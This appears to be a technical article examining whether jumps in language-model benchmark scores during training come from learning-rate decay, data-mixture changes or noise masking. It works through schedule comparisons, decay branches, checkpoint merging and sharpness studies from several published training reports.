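Developers are unlikely to keep the learning rate constant just to avoid this problem. According to *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026), a good schedule reaches a much lower loss than any constant rate in a similar number of updates. The paper also reports that very little is known about the best schedule shape, so schedules will probably continue to differ between runs.

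If the noise floor stays proportional to the learning rate throughout training, the schedule determines when it disappears. The table shows how much of the floor disappears in different parts of a run under each of the four schedules compared earlier.

| Schedule | First half | 50–80% of the run | 80–90% | 90–100% | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
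| Step | 0% | 0% | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Cosine | 50% | 40% | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The step schedule produces the sharpest jumps. The version in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) cuts the learning rate tenfold each time, which would remove about nine tenths of the remaining noise floor almost at once. In a small simulation with noisy gradients in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the average loss over the last 50 steps was 0.2142 at a constant rate and 0.0025 with step decay.

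With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the loss falls throughout the decay, and the shape of the decay determines when most of the fall happens. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained a 210-million-parameter model at a constant rate for 26,400 steps, then lowered the rate to zero over the last 6,600 steps, or 20% of the run. They tried several decay shapes from the same checkpoint. Each time, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) dropped sharply, and its curve closely followed the shape of the learning rate.

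A noise floor proportional to the learning rate would produce this pattern. With such a floor, the shape of the decay can also change when a skill appears. One shape falls quickly at first and reaches half the peak rate a quarter of the way through the decay, at about step 28,050. Another falls slowly at first and reaches half the peak at about step 31,070. The two shapes would give dates about 3,000 steps apart, or 9% of the run, for a skill that appeared once the noise floor had halved, even though both models had the same weights at step 26,400.

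Projects also differ in how long the decay lasts. Wen and colleagues got similar final losses with decays of 8% to 12% of the run, while Belloni and colleagues used 20% for their language model. The LLM-jp-4 developers found that a 20,000-step decay in a 100,000-step test run already ended with a lower loss than a cosine schedule. In the invented run, a longer decay would make the jump less steep and make it easier to disagree about which point counts as the onset.

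A cosine schedule also distorts the curve, though without an obvious jump. Between 25% and 75% of the run, the learning rate falls from 85% to 15% of its peak, which removes 70% of the noise floor. With a noise floor of 0.3, that lowers the loss by 0.21, equal to the progress from 2.1 trillion tokens at full speed in the invented run. A researcher could easily mistake the resulting smooth rise in scores for faster learning in the middle of training.

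In a cosine schedule, the learning rate at an intermediate checkpoint depends on where the developers planned to stop, which Xu (2026) calls the schedule's "hidden endpoint" in *Survey of Optimizers*. Suppose two runs have the same peak rate, but one is planned for 5 trillion tokens and the other for 10 trillion. After 5 trillion tokens, the shorter run's learning rate is zero and the longer run's is still half its peak, so the longer run's noise floor is also half what it was at the peak. Its lower score at that point doesn't mean it learned less.

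*ZEMA* (2026), a paper on a new optimiser, reports scores from as early as 0.4 billion tokens into runs that follow a 3.2-billion-token cosine schedule. At that point the learning rate is still about 96% of its peak. The paper warns that a run planned to end at 0.4 billion tokens, with its rate fully lowered, would give a different score. Comparisons between the two optimisers it tests remain fair at the same checkpoint, because both followed the same schedule.

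### When lowering the rate makes no difference

The one-weight calculation assumed that the random error in the gradient is the same size everywhere. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules*, show that there may be no noise floor if the error shrinks as the model approaches the minimum. This can happen when a model is large enough to fit every training example, because the gradient at the minimum is then zero for every batch.

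If the standard deviation of the error is c times the gradient, the average of x² no longer gains a fixed amount r²s² at each step. Instead, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies it by (1 − rh)² + r²h²c². With rh = 0.5 and c = 0.5 this factor is 0.31, so the excess loss falls towards zero at a constant learning rate, and lowering the rate only slows the fall.

The optimiser also matters. Some methods use only the sign of the gradient, or rescale the gradient to a fixed length, so their steps don't shrink near the minimum. If a sign-based method moves a weight by exactly r at each step, a weight within r/2 of its best value will be more than r/2 away after the next step. Singh and colleagues prove that this creates a noise floor proportional to r², even when the gradient error vanishes at the minimum. A tenfold cut in the rate would then remove 99% of that floor. If part of the error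 does not vanish, every method they consider has a noise floor, and lowering the rate helps them all.

In their simulations, the effect of learning-rate decay depended heavily on the optimiser. They ran plain gradient descent and the sign-based method on the same bowl-shaped loss, with 20 weights, vanishing error and the same kind of noise. Under plain gradient descent, the final loss was about 22 times higher when the decay took up 95% of the run than when there was no decay. Under the sign-based method, the best decay lowered the final loss by a factor of more than a million.

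They also trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and its gradient error shrank by a factor of several hundred during training. Lowering the learning rate over 95% of the run made the final training loss 2.4 times higher for plain gradient descent and 3.5 times higher for Adam, and helped only the sign-based method. Adam behaved like plain gradient descent because its steps also shrank as the gradient did. Accuracy on new images was 98–99% under every learning rate schedule, so a researcher who used that score to date when the network learned to recognise digits would see no jump from lowering it.

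Language models probably differ during pre-training because, as Belloni and colleagues point out, they rarely see the same text twice and end training with a loss far from zero. Different batches will therefore keep pulling the weights in different directions, and some of the gradient error should remain. The sharp falls in loss when the learning rate is lowered support this. Singh and colleagues suggest checking it directly by measuring whether the gradient's variation between small batches shrinks along with the gradient. Because gradients get smaller over training, any part of the error that doesn't shrink matters most late in the run.

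The noise floor may not explain the whole jump. In practice, decays over roughly 20–35% of a run work well, but in every model that Singh and colleagues analyse, the best choice is either no decay or a decay over nearly the whole run. They suggest that the missing factor could be learning new features, a limited supply of data, or changes in the training dynamics over time. Belloni and colleagues found that the model moves into more sharply curved regions of the loss during the decay, and argue that smaller steps let it follow directions it could not follow at the higher rate. So some of the improvement could be new learning made possible by the lower rate.

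Dremov and colleagues looked for changes inside the model as the learning rate decayed. Every 1,000 steps, they trained a simple predictor on each layer's output to predict the next token. The predictions improved at every depth, with the largest relative gains in the final layers. They did not reach a useful conclusion about what had changed in the model, and left the effect on specific skills to future work.

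## Was it the learning rate, or the data that changed with it?

The main run's record is often not enough to tell which one caused a jump in scores, because many developers change the training data when they start lowering the learning rate. Experiments that change one thing at a time show that either can cause a jump. Scores have risen sharply soon after the learning rate began to fall, even though the data stayed the same, and new data has produced the same kind of rise while the learning rate was increasing.

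### Several changes at one step

In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) trained a Tamil language model with 2.5 billion parameters on 43.5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 6.5 billion more while the rate fell linearly to a tenth of its peak. When the decay began, they also cut the number of datasets from 63 to 27 and doubled the context length (the longest stretch of text the model reads at once) to 8,192 tokens. Instruction data, meaning written requests paired with answers, made up 23% of the tokens in the new mixture. The training loss dropped at the switch, and they say the loss curve can't show how much each change contributed.

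A change in the data can lower the training loss while the model stays the same. Suppose a model's loss is 2.4 on web pages and 1.9 on edited text such as books. If edited text makes up 10% of the mixture, the average loss is 2.35. Raising its share to 30% lowers the average to 2.25 with the same weights. A longer context can have a similar effect, because earlier text makes the next token easier to predict. In Agaram's case, the longer context could only affect documents longer than 4,096 tokens, which contained 20% of the tokens in the constant-rate stage.

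The new data and longer context are more likely than the learning rate to have caused a sudden drop at the switch. The rate fell over 12,398 steps and was still at 93% of its peak 1,000 steps into the decay, so a noise floor proportional to the rate would have shrunk by only 7% by then. Between that point and the end of the run, the loss on held-out text fell from 2.080 to 1.903 while the mixture and context stayed the same. The falling rate can account for at most that 0.18 drop, and probably less, because the model was also still learning from the new mixture. The loss at the end of the constant-rate stage was 2.441, but Kumaresan and colleagues measured it on different held-out text, so it can't be compared directly with the later losses.

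In *MiniLingua*, Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025) saw loss drop sharply during the learning-rate decay stage of training a one-billion-parameter model for 13 European languages. They attribute the drop to the data, because they had raised the share of high-quality text, such as news, books and encyclopedias, for that stage. But the learning rate fell to zero over the same steps, so it could have caused some or all of the drop.

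The decay-stage runs used several data mixtures. The final test loss was 2.30 with 10% high-quality text and 2.16 with 30%, so the richer mixture lowered the loss by about 0.14. None of these runs kept the learning rate constant, so they don't show how much the change in learning rate lowered the loss.

Their schedule makes the explanation more plausible than it would be for most runs. They had cut the rate fivefold at about step 46,000 of 715,000 because the model was improving more slowly. If the noise floor is proportional to the rate, that cut removed 80% of it, leaving only 20% for the final decay to remove. The high-quality data arrived much later, so the loss curve around step 46,000 would also show how strongly this model responds to a lower rate.

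### The decay branch as a control

A decay branch, a side run in which the learning rate falls, can separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the data if it trains on the same data mixture as the main run, at the same context length. Researchers compare the end of the branch with the main run at the same token count, and the gap between the two scores is the effect of lowering the learning rate.

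Liu and colleagues made branches of this kind with the 8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 model. Each branch lowered the learning rate to zero over 100,000 steps, or about 0.21 trillion tokens, and the three branches ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores rose rapidly soon after each decay began. The developers kept the data mixture, sampling weights and sequence length the same throughout this phase, so new data can't explain the rises. The main run had to continue at the full rate past the first two branches to reach the third, so it serves as a control for those two.

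A single training run produced jumps at about 1.9, 4.0 and 6.1 trillion tokens, each at the point where the developers chose to start a learning rate decay. Someone who saw only the finished model's record would find the jump at 6.1 trillion and might take it for the date when the model became much more capable.

In the second phase, the developers switched to a mixture with more mathematics and code at 6.3 trillion tokens, but didn't start lowering the learning rate until about 10 trillion. Scores improved gradually over the 3.8 trillion tokens in between, then rose sharply when the decay began.

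The rise was largest on BBH_CoT, a set of hard reasoning tasks for which the model writes out its steps, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Both require several correct steps to reach a right answer, so the p^k effect may have exaggerated the rise. The corpus had contained GSM8K material since the first phase, so this material was not first added when the learning rate decayed.

The boundary at 6.3 trillion tokens is harder to interpret because the developers changed the data mixture there and also raised the batch size from 512 to 2,048 sequences. Averaging over four times as many sequences cuts the variance of the gradient error to a quarter, and by the one-weight formula it cuts the noise floor by the same factor at a given learning rate. The learning rate also rose back to its peak, because the second phase started from a checkpoint that had been through a decay. A mathematical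 skill that appeared just after the boundary might therefore be due partly to the larger batches and partly to the new mathematics data.

After pre-training, Liu and colleagues ran a further stage in which they mixed the earlier text half-and-half with instruction data and raised the learning rate over 2,000 steps to half its former peak. Scores on GSM8K, BBH_CoT and two other tests rose quickly during that increase. A higher rate should add noise and lower the scores, so the new data almost certainly caused the rise. GSM8K and BBH_CoT had also jumped earlier, but that time because the learning rate fell. GSM8K declined later in the instruction-data stage, which the developers think may reflect temporary specialisation to the new mixture.

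Two other experiments support the view that the rate alone can cause a jump. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on a trillion tokens under cosine, linear and warmup-stable-decay schedules. The warmup-stable-decay run had the highest loss while its learning rate was constant, then its loss dropped rapidly once the decay began. All three runs ended with almost the same loss and similar benchmark scores, so the drop only brought that run level with the others.

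*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) compares two runs that trained on 2 trillion tokens, one with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and the other with a peak of 0.0006. In both runs, the rate then fell to zero over 100 billion high-quality tokens. The runs finished at 73.8 and 73.9 on a suite of standard tests. The higher-rate run had been worse before the final stage and gained more during it. Because both runs switched to the same data, the difference in their gains came from the learning rate. The switch may also have improved both runs' scores, but this design can't measure that effect. The final scores weren't as close on every test, and the higher-rate run finished 2.8 points ahead on GSM8K.

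### The same decay with different data

Researchers can also keep the schedule fixed and vary the data. Li and colleagues started two branches from one constant-rate checkpoint of their 1.9-billion-parameter model and lowered the learning rate over 50,000 steps in each. Both branches used natural text with a larger share of books, papers and encyclopedias than before, and one also included 7% instruction data.

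The table compares the branches with the checkpoint Bilibili saved before the decay. The branches probably started from that checkpoint or one close to it. Its scores come from the model card for *Index-1.9B-Constant-LR*. ARC-C and ARC-E consist of science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test | Before decay | Natural text | With 7% instruction data |
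|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35.30 | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-C | 32.96 | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| ARC-E | 48.75 | 61.61 | 78.86 |
| HellaSwag | 59.94 | 63.21 | 57.80 |
| GSM8K | not reported | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval | not reported | 12.20 | 18.29 |

Both branches improved sharply on MMLU as they entered the learning rate decay. Only the instruction data differed between them, so it accounts for the 7.5-point gap at the end. The 8.5-point rise from the earlier checkpoint to the natural-text branch could come from the falling learning rate, the additional curated text, or both. A third branch with the old data mixture and a falling learning rate would have separated these effects.

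The instruction data may have taught the model both the subject matter and how to answer test questions. Li and colleagues present the comparison as a measurement of how much such data inflates scores. A jump on MMLU during this decay is therefore weak evidence that the model learned law or chemistry at that point.

The 5-point fall on HellaSwag should be treated with more caution, because instruction data had the opposite effect in the released versions of the model. The version with instruction data scored 80.69 and the one without it 62.63, a gain of 18 points. The decay lasted 400 billion tokens in these versions instead of about 200 billion, but the report doesn't explain why the effect reversed.

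The scoring may contribute to it. For HellaSwag and the two ARC tests, the developers scored each model on both the text of the answer options and their letters, and reported the higher result. Suppose one method gives a steady 60% while the other rises from 30% to 80% at a constant rate over the decay. The reported score stays at 60% for the first three-fifths of the decay and then starts to climb, although neither method's rate of improvement has changed.

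*KletterMix* (2026), a study of German training text, uses the same approach with more mixtures. In each of five runs, the researchers loaded the same OLMo 3 checkpoint, raised the learning rate over 58 steps, then lowered it to zero over the rest of a 12-billion-token budget. The runs differed only in the share of German text from the researchers' new dataset, so differences between the finished models reflect the data. The gain from the starting checkpoint to any finished model can't be attributed to the data alone, because every run also lowered the learning rate and started with a fresh optimiser.

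### When the two effects don't add up

To measure the effects of both the learning rate and the data, researchers need four runs from the same checkpoint. In this invented example, the score at the checkpoint is 40, and each run continues for the same number of tokens.

| | Old mixture | New mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 41 | 44 |
| Falling rate | 47 | 54 |

Lowering the learning rate adds 6 points with the old data mixture, and changing the mixture adds 3 points at the constant rate. Making both changes adds 13 points, 4 more than the sum. A researcher who counts the learning rate first credits it with 6 points and the data with 7, while one who counts the data first credits the data with 3 and the learning rate with 10. Both splits are valid, so anyone claiming that most of a jump came from the data has to state how the learning rate was set in the comparison.

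Li and colleagues ran a related test that compared a cosine schedule with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. Warmup-stable-decay with the extra data gave the best average score, 38.10. Under the cosine schedule, the extra data made the final score slightly worse. They guess that the model needs time to adapt to a new mixture and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too small for it to do so. If a cosine schedule ends at zero, its rate is about 2% of the peak when the last 10% begins. The test shows that the effect of the data depends on the schedule, but both schedules end at a low rate, so it has no constant-rate runs like those in the table above.

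Other work finds that the learning-rate schedule changes what a model gets from its data. According to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), lowering the rate only over the last 10% of training, instead of throughout, made training on a mathematics dataset about 28 times more data-efficient. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) points out that developers usually couple the two schedules without having shown that this is best. It tests the same data schedules under different learning-rate schedules, with total compute fixed.

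Three things changed at once in Agaram's training, so testing every combination would take eight branches. The decay stage took 17.6 hours of a pre-training run that lasted about 149 hours and cost about $4,765, so seven more branches would have cost roughly $3,900. The developers had capped pre-training at $5,000.

A cheaper design would run only some of the combinations. Liu and colleagues tested five changes to their corpus with eight combinations instead of all 32, chosen so that they could estimate the average effect of each change. For Agaram, this approach would take four branches: one with only the falling rate, one with only the new mixture, one with only the longer context, and the actual run with all three. The extra cost would be about $1,700. But the design assumes that the changes barely affect one another, and the Index experiment gives reason to doubt this for the rate and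 the data. Four branches that vary just those two, all with the longer context, would cost about the same and would measure how they interact.

### A surge with the rate and the mixture unchanged

One jump in the Index record fits neither explanation. For the first trillion tokens, the 1.9-billion-parameter model scored around 26% on MMLU and 27% on C-Eval. Between 1.0 and 1.2 trillion tokens, the scores rose to about 33% and 36%, though the learning rate was constant and the data mixture had not changed. Li and colleagues say they can't explain the surge, but suggest that good data and a large, stable learning rate let the model improve before the decay. Both were in place from early in the run, so this doesn't explain the timing.

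MMLU rose by about 7 points in 0.2 trillion tokens, far more than sampling noise would explain, and then by only about 2 more in the remaining 1.2 trillion before the decay. But 0.2 trillion tokens is about 50,000 steps at this model's batch size, or two days of training. The copying skill in Pythia appeared within 1,000 steps, so the Index surge could be a much slower process that looks abrupt on a plot of the whole run.

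Guessing gives 25% on both exams, so the scores before the surge are almost no evidence of whether the model was getting closer to answering the questions. A strong preference for one answer letter, as described earlier, could have hidden steady progress. Suppose the preference for the letter A is 1.0 on the logarithmic scale, and the preference for the correct option grows from zero by 0.1 every 100 billion tokens. If nothing else affects its choice, the model picks A every time until 1 trillion tokens and then starts choosing correctly, even though its preference for the correct option grew at a constant rate. The questions on a real exam differ, so the rise would be more gradual.

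Scores on the two exams also rose together, although one exam is in English and the other in Chinese. The model may have learned something the exams have in common, such as how to use the five worked examples before each question or how to match a letter to an option. This seems at least as likely as a burst of new knowledge in both languages at once.

The most useful measurement would be a continuous score at every saved checkpoint from about 0.5 to 1.5 trillion tokens. For each letter, researchers could measure how much higher its log-odds are when it is the correct answer than when it is not, which removes any fixed preference for that letter. If this measure climbs steadily throughout, the surge is an artifact of scoring by accuracy. If it stays near zero and then climbs steeply, the model probably changed, and the checkpoint spacing limits how precisely the change can be dated.

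Scoring the same questions by the text of each option, without letters, would test whether the model learned the exam format. If accuracy rose smoothly with text scoring but jumped with letter scoring, that would mean the model gained the knowledge gradually and learned late how to express it. A jump in both would suggest a broader change.

Du and colleagues found that their models began to beat guessing on MMLU and C-Eval when the training loss fell to about 2.2. If the Index model reached a similar loss at around 1 trillion tokens, its surge may be the same phenomenon. Such a match would only be suggestive, because loss values depend on the tokenizer and the text.

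Some explanations need more training to test. The mixture kept the same proportions during the surge, but the documents in it changed. The model's behaviour could also have changed if the job was interrupted and resumed with the wrong optimiser state. The developers could check the logs for interruptions, then restart from 0.9 trillion tokens with the text in a different order and save checkpoints more often. If the surge happened at the same point again, that would suggest it depended on the state of the model, whereas a surge that moved or vanished would point to particular text or an event in the original run. Repeating 0.3 trillion tokens would take about three days on the same 128 processors at the original speed.

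Outside researchers can't do most of this, because the intermediate checkpoint Bilibili released comes from the end of the constant-rate phase, more than a trillion tokens after the surge.

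## Did the model have the skill before the learning rate fell?

For average benchmark scores, the answer is mostly yes. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from a constant-rate run raises the scores about as much as decaying the learning rate does, so noise was probably hiding much of what the model could do. But decay also changes the model in ways that averaging doesn't, and the evidence is too coarse to show whether the model already had a particular skill.

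Suppose a model scores 40% on a maths test when its learning rate starts to fall and 50% at the end of the decay. Two explanations predict this same curve. The model may already have been able to solve the extra questions, with the noise floor masking the skill, or it may have learned to solve them during the decay, by taking steps small enough to make progress that larger steps couldn't.

### The date as saved and the recoverable date

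Whether a checkpoint has a skill depends on what a researcher may do to the weights before testing them. If the weights are tested as saved, the onset is the first checkpoint that passes. A researcher can also apply the same short procedure to every checkpoint before testing, such as averaging its weights with those of neighbouring checkpoints or training it for another 100 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate. The first checkpoint to pass after this procedure marks when the skill became recoverable, which is usually earlier.

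The as-saved date is useful for describing what a particular copy would have done if someone had run it. The recoverable date is more useful for attribution, because text that the model trained on after that date can't be the original source of the skill. This is strictly true only if the recovery procedure adds no training text. A decay branch does add text, which could itself teach the skill.

Researchers have to fix the further-training procedure in advance and keep it short, because almost any checkpoint could acquire almost any skill with enough training. The date when a skill became recoverable is meaningful only relative to the procedure used to recover it.

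### Why averaging imitates a decay

*WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the learning rate constant to the end of the run and merging checkpoints instead of decaying the learning rate. It shows that a merged model has the same weights as a run whose updates gradually shrank.

1. Each checkpoint equals W₀ minus all the updates since, so W₁ = W₀ − u₁, W₂ = W₀ − u₁ − u₂ and W₃ = W₀ − u₁ − u₂ − u₃.
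2. The first update is part of three of the four checkpoints, the second is part of two, and the third is part of one.
3. The average of the four is therefore W₀ − ¾u₁ − ½u₂ − ¼u₃.

Each successive update counts for less, as it would under a linear decay. Unequal shares in the average imitate other decay schedules. Scaling the three updates by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 requires a share of 0.1 for the last checkpoint, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for W₂, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for W₁, and the remaining 0.1 for W₀. The factors can't increase from one update to the next, because one of the shares would then be negative.

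Merging only approximates a real decay. In a real decay, smaller steps lead to different weights and so to different updates, while merging reuses the updates made at the full rate. The derivation also ignores the optimiser's running averages. But reusing the full-rate updates makes merging a good test of masking. A merged model has taken no small steps and has trained on no text that its last checkpoint hadn't, so if merging brings out a skill, the skill didn't come from the low rate or from new text.

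The date found by merging also depends on how many checkpoints are averaged. In the invented run used to explain the noise floor, the loss falls by 0.1 per trillion tokens and noise adds 0.3. If the noise in each checkpoint is independent, averaging n checkpoints divides that 0.3 by n. If the averaged checkpoints span 75 billion tokens, the merged model also matches the run's progress about 37.5 billion tokens earlier, which adds 0.004 to its loss.

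| Procedure | Noise left in the loss | Onset (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None, tested as saved | 0.300 | 8.0 |
| Average of 4 checkpoints | 0.075 | 5.8 |
| Average of 16 checkpoints | 0.019 | 5.2 |
| Instant cooling to a rate of zero | 0 | 5.0 |

### Merged checkpoints against real decays

Tian and colleagues tested the idea on a model that uses about 1.4 billion of its 16.3 billion parameters for each token. They started learning-rate decay runs of 100 billion tokens at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens. For comparison, they averaged four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens of the constant-rate run. The averaged models scored close to the decayed models throughout.

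They therefore recommend merging to estimate how strong a checkpoint would be after the learning rate decays. Merging needs only the saved checkpoints, whereas the five decay runs took 500 billion tokens of extra training. A researcher with closely spaced checkpoints could plot the merged and as-saved scores together and see when a skill appears in each, without training anything.

A second experiment varied the number of checkpoints merged within a window of 80 billion tokens. The table gives the published averages and an average that excludes the language tests.

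| Checkpoints merged | Spacing (billion tokens) | Published average | Average without language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 60.33 | 59.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 62.77 | 60.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 63.36 | 61.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 63.78 | 61.9 |
| 16 | 5 | 63.63 | 61.8 |

The published gain of 3.3 points from merging sixteen checkpoints instead of using one is too large. The category scores reproduce the single-checkpoint average of 60.33 only if it covers 41 tests, and the merged average of 63.63 only if it covers 39. The language score rises from 65 to about 80, probably because the merged results omit two difficult question-answering tests. On the 35 tests in the other categories, the gain is 2.3 points.

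Those corrected averages fit the noise explanation well. If noise causes the shortfall and scores respond to it roughly in proportion, each doubling of the number of checkpoints should halve the remaining gap, so each gain should be about half the previous one. The successive gains are 1.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.1 points, which roughly halve until the last step.

Tian and colleagues also merged checkpoints saved during a decay and, in a separate experiment, started a decay from a merged model. Neither combination ended with a better score than decay alone. If decay mainly taught new skills and merging mainly removed noise, their gains should have added up, at least partly. The result suggests that both mostly do the same thing.

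### Comparing the two skill by skill

Even if average scores match, some skills could still need the small steps of a low learning rate. The best comparison of individual tests comes from two branches that started from the same checkpoint at 10.2 trillion tokens and trained on up to 400 billion tokens of the same high-quality text. Tian and colleagues lowered the learning rate in one branch and kept it constant in the other so that they could merge its checkpoints.

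With equal shares, the merged model averaged 63.95 over 41 tests, against 62.67 for the decayed model. It scored higher on 28 tests and lower on 13, with the largest deficit, 1.6 points, on a programming test. The decayed model scored higher on GSM8K (83.6 to 82.6), and the merged model scored higher on MATH, a set of harder maths problems (50.0 to 48.3). The 41 tests gave no clear evidence that any skill depended on training steps at a low learning rate.

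This is weaker evidence about masking than the 80-billion-token test. The published scores don't include each test's result at the shared starting checkpoint, and both branches could have learned from the high-quality text. Tian and colleagues also reported the best-scoring model from each method, and merging offered more combinations to choose from, so its overall lead may be partly due to selection.

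A merged model's score on a given test can depend heavily on the share given to each checkpoint. On a set of Chinese college-entrance questions, the merged model scored 39.6 with equal shares and 48.4 with shares that imitated another learning-rate decay shape. The two versions could give very different dates for when that skill became recoverable.

The decayed model also ended with a lower loss, 0.675 against 0.697, so decay improved its predictions in a way that merging did not, though this did not raise its benchmark scores.

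### Skills that averaging can miss

A run may be close to having a skill even if a merged model fails the test. *Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides a checkpoint's excess loss into three parts: displacement from the best weights that further averaging can't remove, oscillation within the run, and the effect of the particular path the run took. Averaging checkpoints from one run reduces only the oscillation.

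Suppose the three parts are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, for a total of 0.10. Averaging four independent checkpoints cuts the second part to about 0.013 and the total to 0.063. Doing this in three independent runs and averaging the results also divides the second and third parts by three, which cuts the total to 0.034. Averaging checkpoints removes less if neighbouring ones have similar errors.

Huang and colleagues saw a gain of this kind in branches that started from one pre-trained model and differed in settings such as data order, learning rate or optimiser. They averaged checkpoints within each branch, then mixed the averages of two branches, and the loss on unseen text fell further. Their experiments covered training on specialised text after the main run, but merging can also help date a capability. If a merged checkpoint passes the test, the skill was recoverable by then, though a failure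 doesn't show that the skill was absent.

### What decay leaves behind

Decay may do more than remove noise, because there are signs that it changes how the model responds to later training. These signs involve sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises around the current weights. In the earlier one-weight model, the weight leaves the valley if the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, because each step then takes it further from the best value. Halving the rate doubles this limit, so a model in decay can settle in steeper places than before.

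In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) estimated sharpness in five language models with public checkpoints by adding small random changes to the weights and measuring how much the predictions shifted. Two of the models, SmolLM3 and Apertus, followed a warmup-stable-decay schedule. In both, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall.

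Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned successive checkpoints, training them briefly on a narrower task, here conversations with an assistant. Fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on six tests of general ability. For SmolLM3, the drop in scores grew sharply at the point where the learning rate had started to fall during pre-training. Fine-tuning had changed the model's internal representations by a constant amount until then, and this change also grew sharply. Rofin and colleagues say they can't technically claim a causal link, because much of their evidence is a correlation in the records of finished runs.

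In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on the same text under constant, warmup-stable-decay, linear and cosine schedules, then fine-tuned each one at its best learning rate. The table shows how far the constant-rate model was from the best decayed model on each measure. A positive number means the constant-rate model did worse on loss or better on scores.

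| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 1 billion, trained on 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |

The order reversed in all three cases, though the 0.3-point lead is small. The tests also changed, from science and common-sense questions before fine-tuning to instruction following, truthfulness and MMLU after it. Some of the reversal may therefore come from the choice of tests.

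Masking could explain part of this result. If the best fine-tuning rate was below the pre-training peak, fine-tuning would have acted as a cooldown and revealed skill that noise had masked in the constant-rate model. That would let the constant-rate model catch up with the decaying-rate model, but not overtake it. Yano and colleagues suggest that sharpness explains the constant-rate model's lead. Models with a decaying rate ended up two to three times sharper, and among the 1-billion-parameter models, sharper ones tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71).

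Sharpness shows that a decayed model isn't simply the earlier model with the noise removed, but it doesn't show that the model learned any skill during the decay. Similarly, Tian and colleagues found that decay made their models' weight matrices much more sensitive to small changes in their input, while merging did not, even though decayed and merged models scored about the same. A recoverable date based on fine-tuning may therefore differ from one based on merging or on a decay branch.

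### A lower rate on the same facts

New text complicates most comparisons of this kind, because the model usually sees new documents as the learning rate falls. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, avoided this by training small models repeatedly on one fixed set of invented biographies. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as an employer and a birth date. The researchers knew how much information the biographies held, so they could convert the loss into a capacity, measured in bits of fact stored per parameter.

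Their main experiment used models whose weights could take only three values. They trained two such models, of about 27 million parameters, at a constant learning rate of 0.0005 until each had seen every biography 1,000 times. The capacities were then 0.338 and 0.353. From these two checkpoints they started new runs on the same biographies, each at a fixed lower rate and most for 500 more passes.

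Every branch with a rate below 0.0003 jumped from about 0.34 to between 0.40 and 0.49 within ten passes. At the average pace of the first 1,000 passes, ten more would have added only about 0.003. The model had already trained on all of these facts many times, so the most likely explanation is that its weights already held much of this information and noise was hiding it. But the ten passes also trained the model on the tested facts, and it may simply learn faster at a lower rate. Merging the constant-rate checkpoints would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

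All eight branches with learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.0002 lost this gain after 170 to 410 passes, mostly collapsing to capacities between 0.1 and 0.2. After 250 passes back at the original rate, three of the collapsed models had capacities of 0.13 to 0.16, while a new model reached 0.27 in the same number of passes. With an onset threshold of 0.38, the constant-rate models never learned the facts, while the branches learned them within ten passes and later lost them.

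Most of that apparent loss of capacity may come from the way capacity is calculated. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar examined collapsed models attribute by attribute, the prediction loss had risen only on the birth month, which the models had never learned to predict. Guessing evenly among twelve months gives a loss of 2.5 nats, but the collapsed models had losses of 6 to 16 nats, so they gave the correct month a very low probability. The capacity formula sums the losses on all attributes, so one very bad prediction can cancel several good ones. With 1.12 million people and 27.3 million parameters, a rise of 6.5 nats on the month removes about 0.38 bits per parameter, more than the model's entire capacity before the drop.

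Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the models really lost, and a second estimate of capacity, based on compression, showed no drop. The collapse is also mostly a problem of low-precision weights, although one of three full-precision models with 50 million parameters failed in a similar way. The immediate gain is more relevant to larger models trained on ordinary text, but it was tested with branches only in the three-value models.

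### Testing a single skill

Researchers could score one checkpoint in four ways to tell whether lowering the learning rate reveals a skill the model already had or teaches the model that skill. If the skill were maths, for example, they would test the checkpoint as saved, after merging it with neighbouring checkpoints, after further training on the usual data mixture with a decaying learning rate, and after the same training with all maths-related text removed.

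| Version of the checkpoint | Maths score |
|---|---|
| As saved | 40 |
| Merged with its neighbours | 47 |
| After a decay without maths text | 48 |
| After a decay with maths text | 52 |

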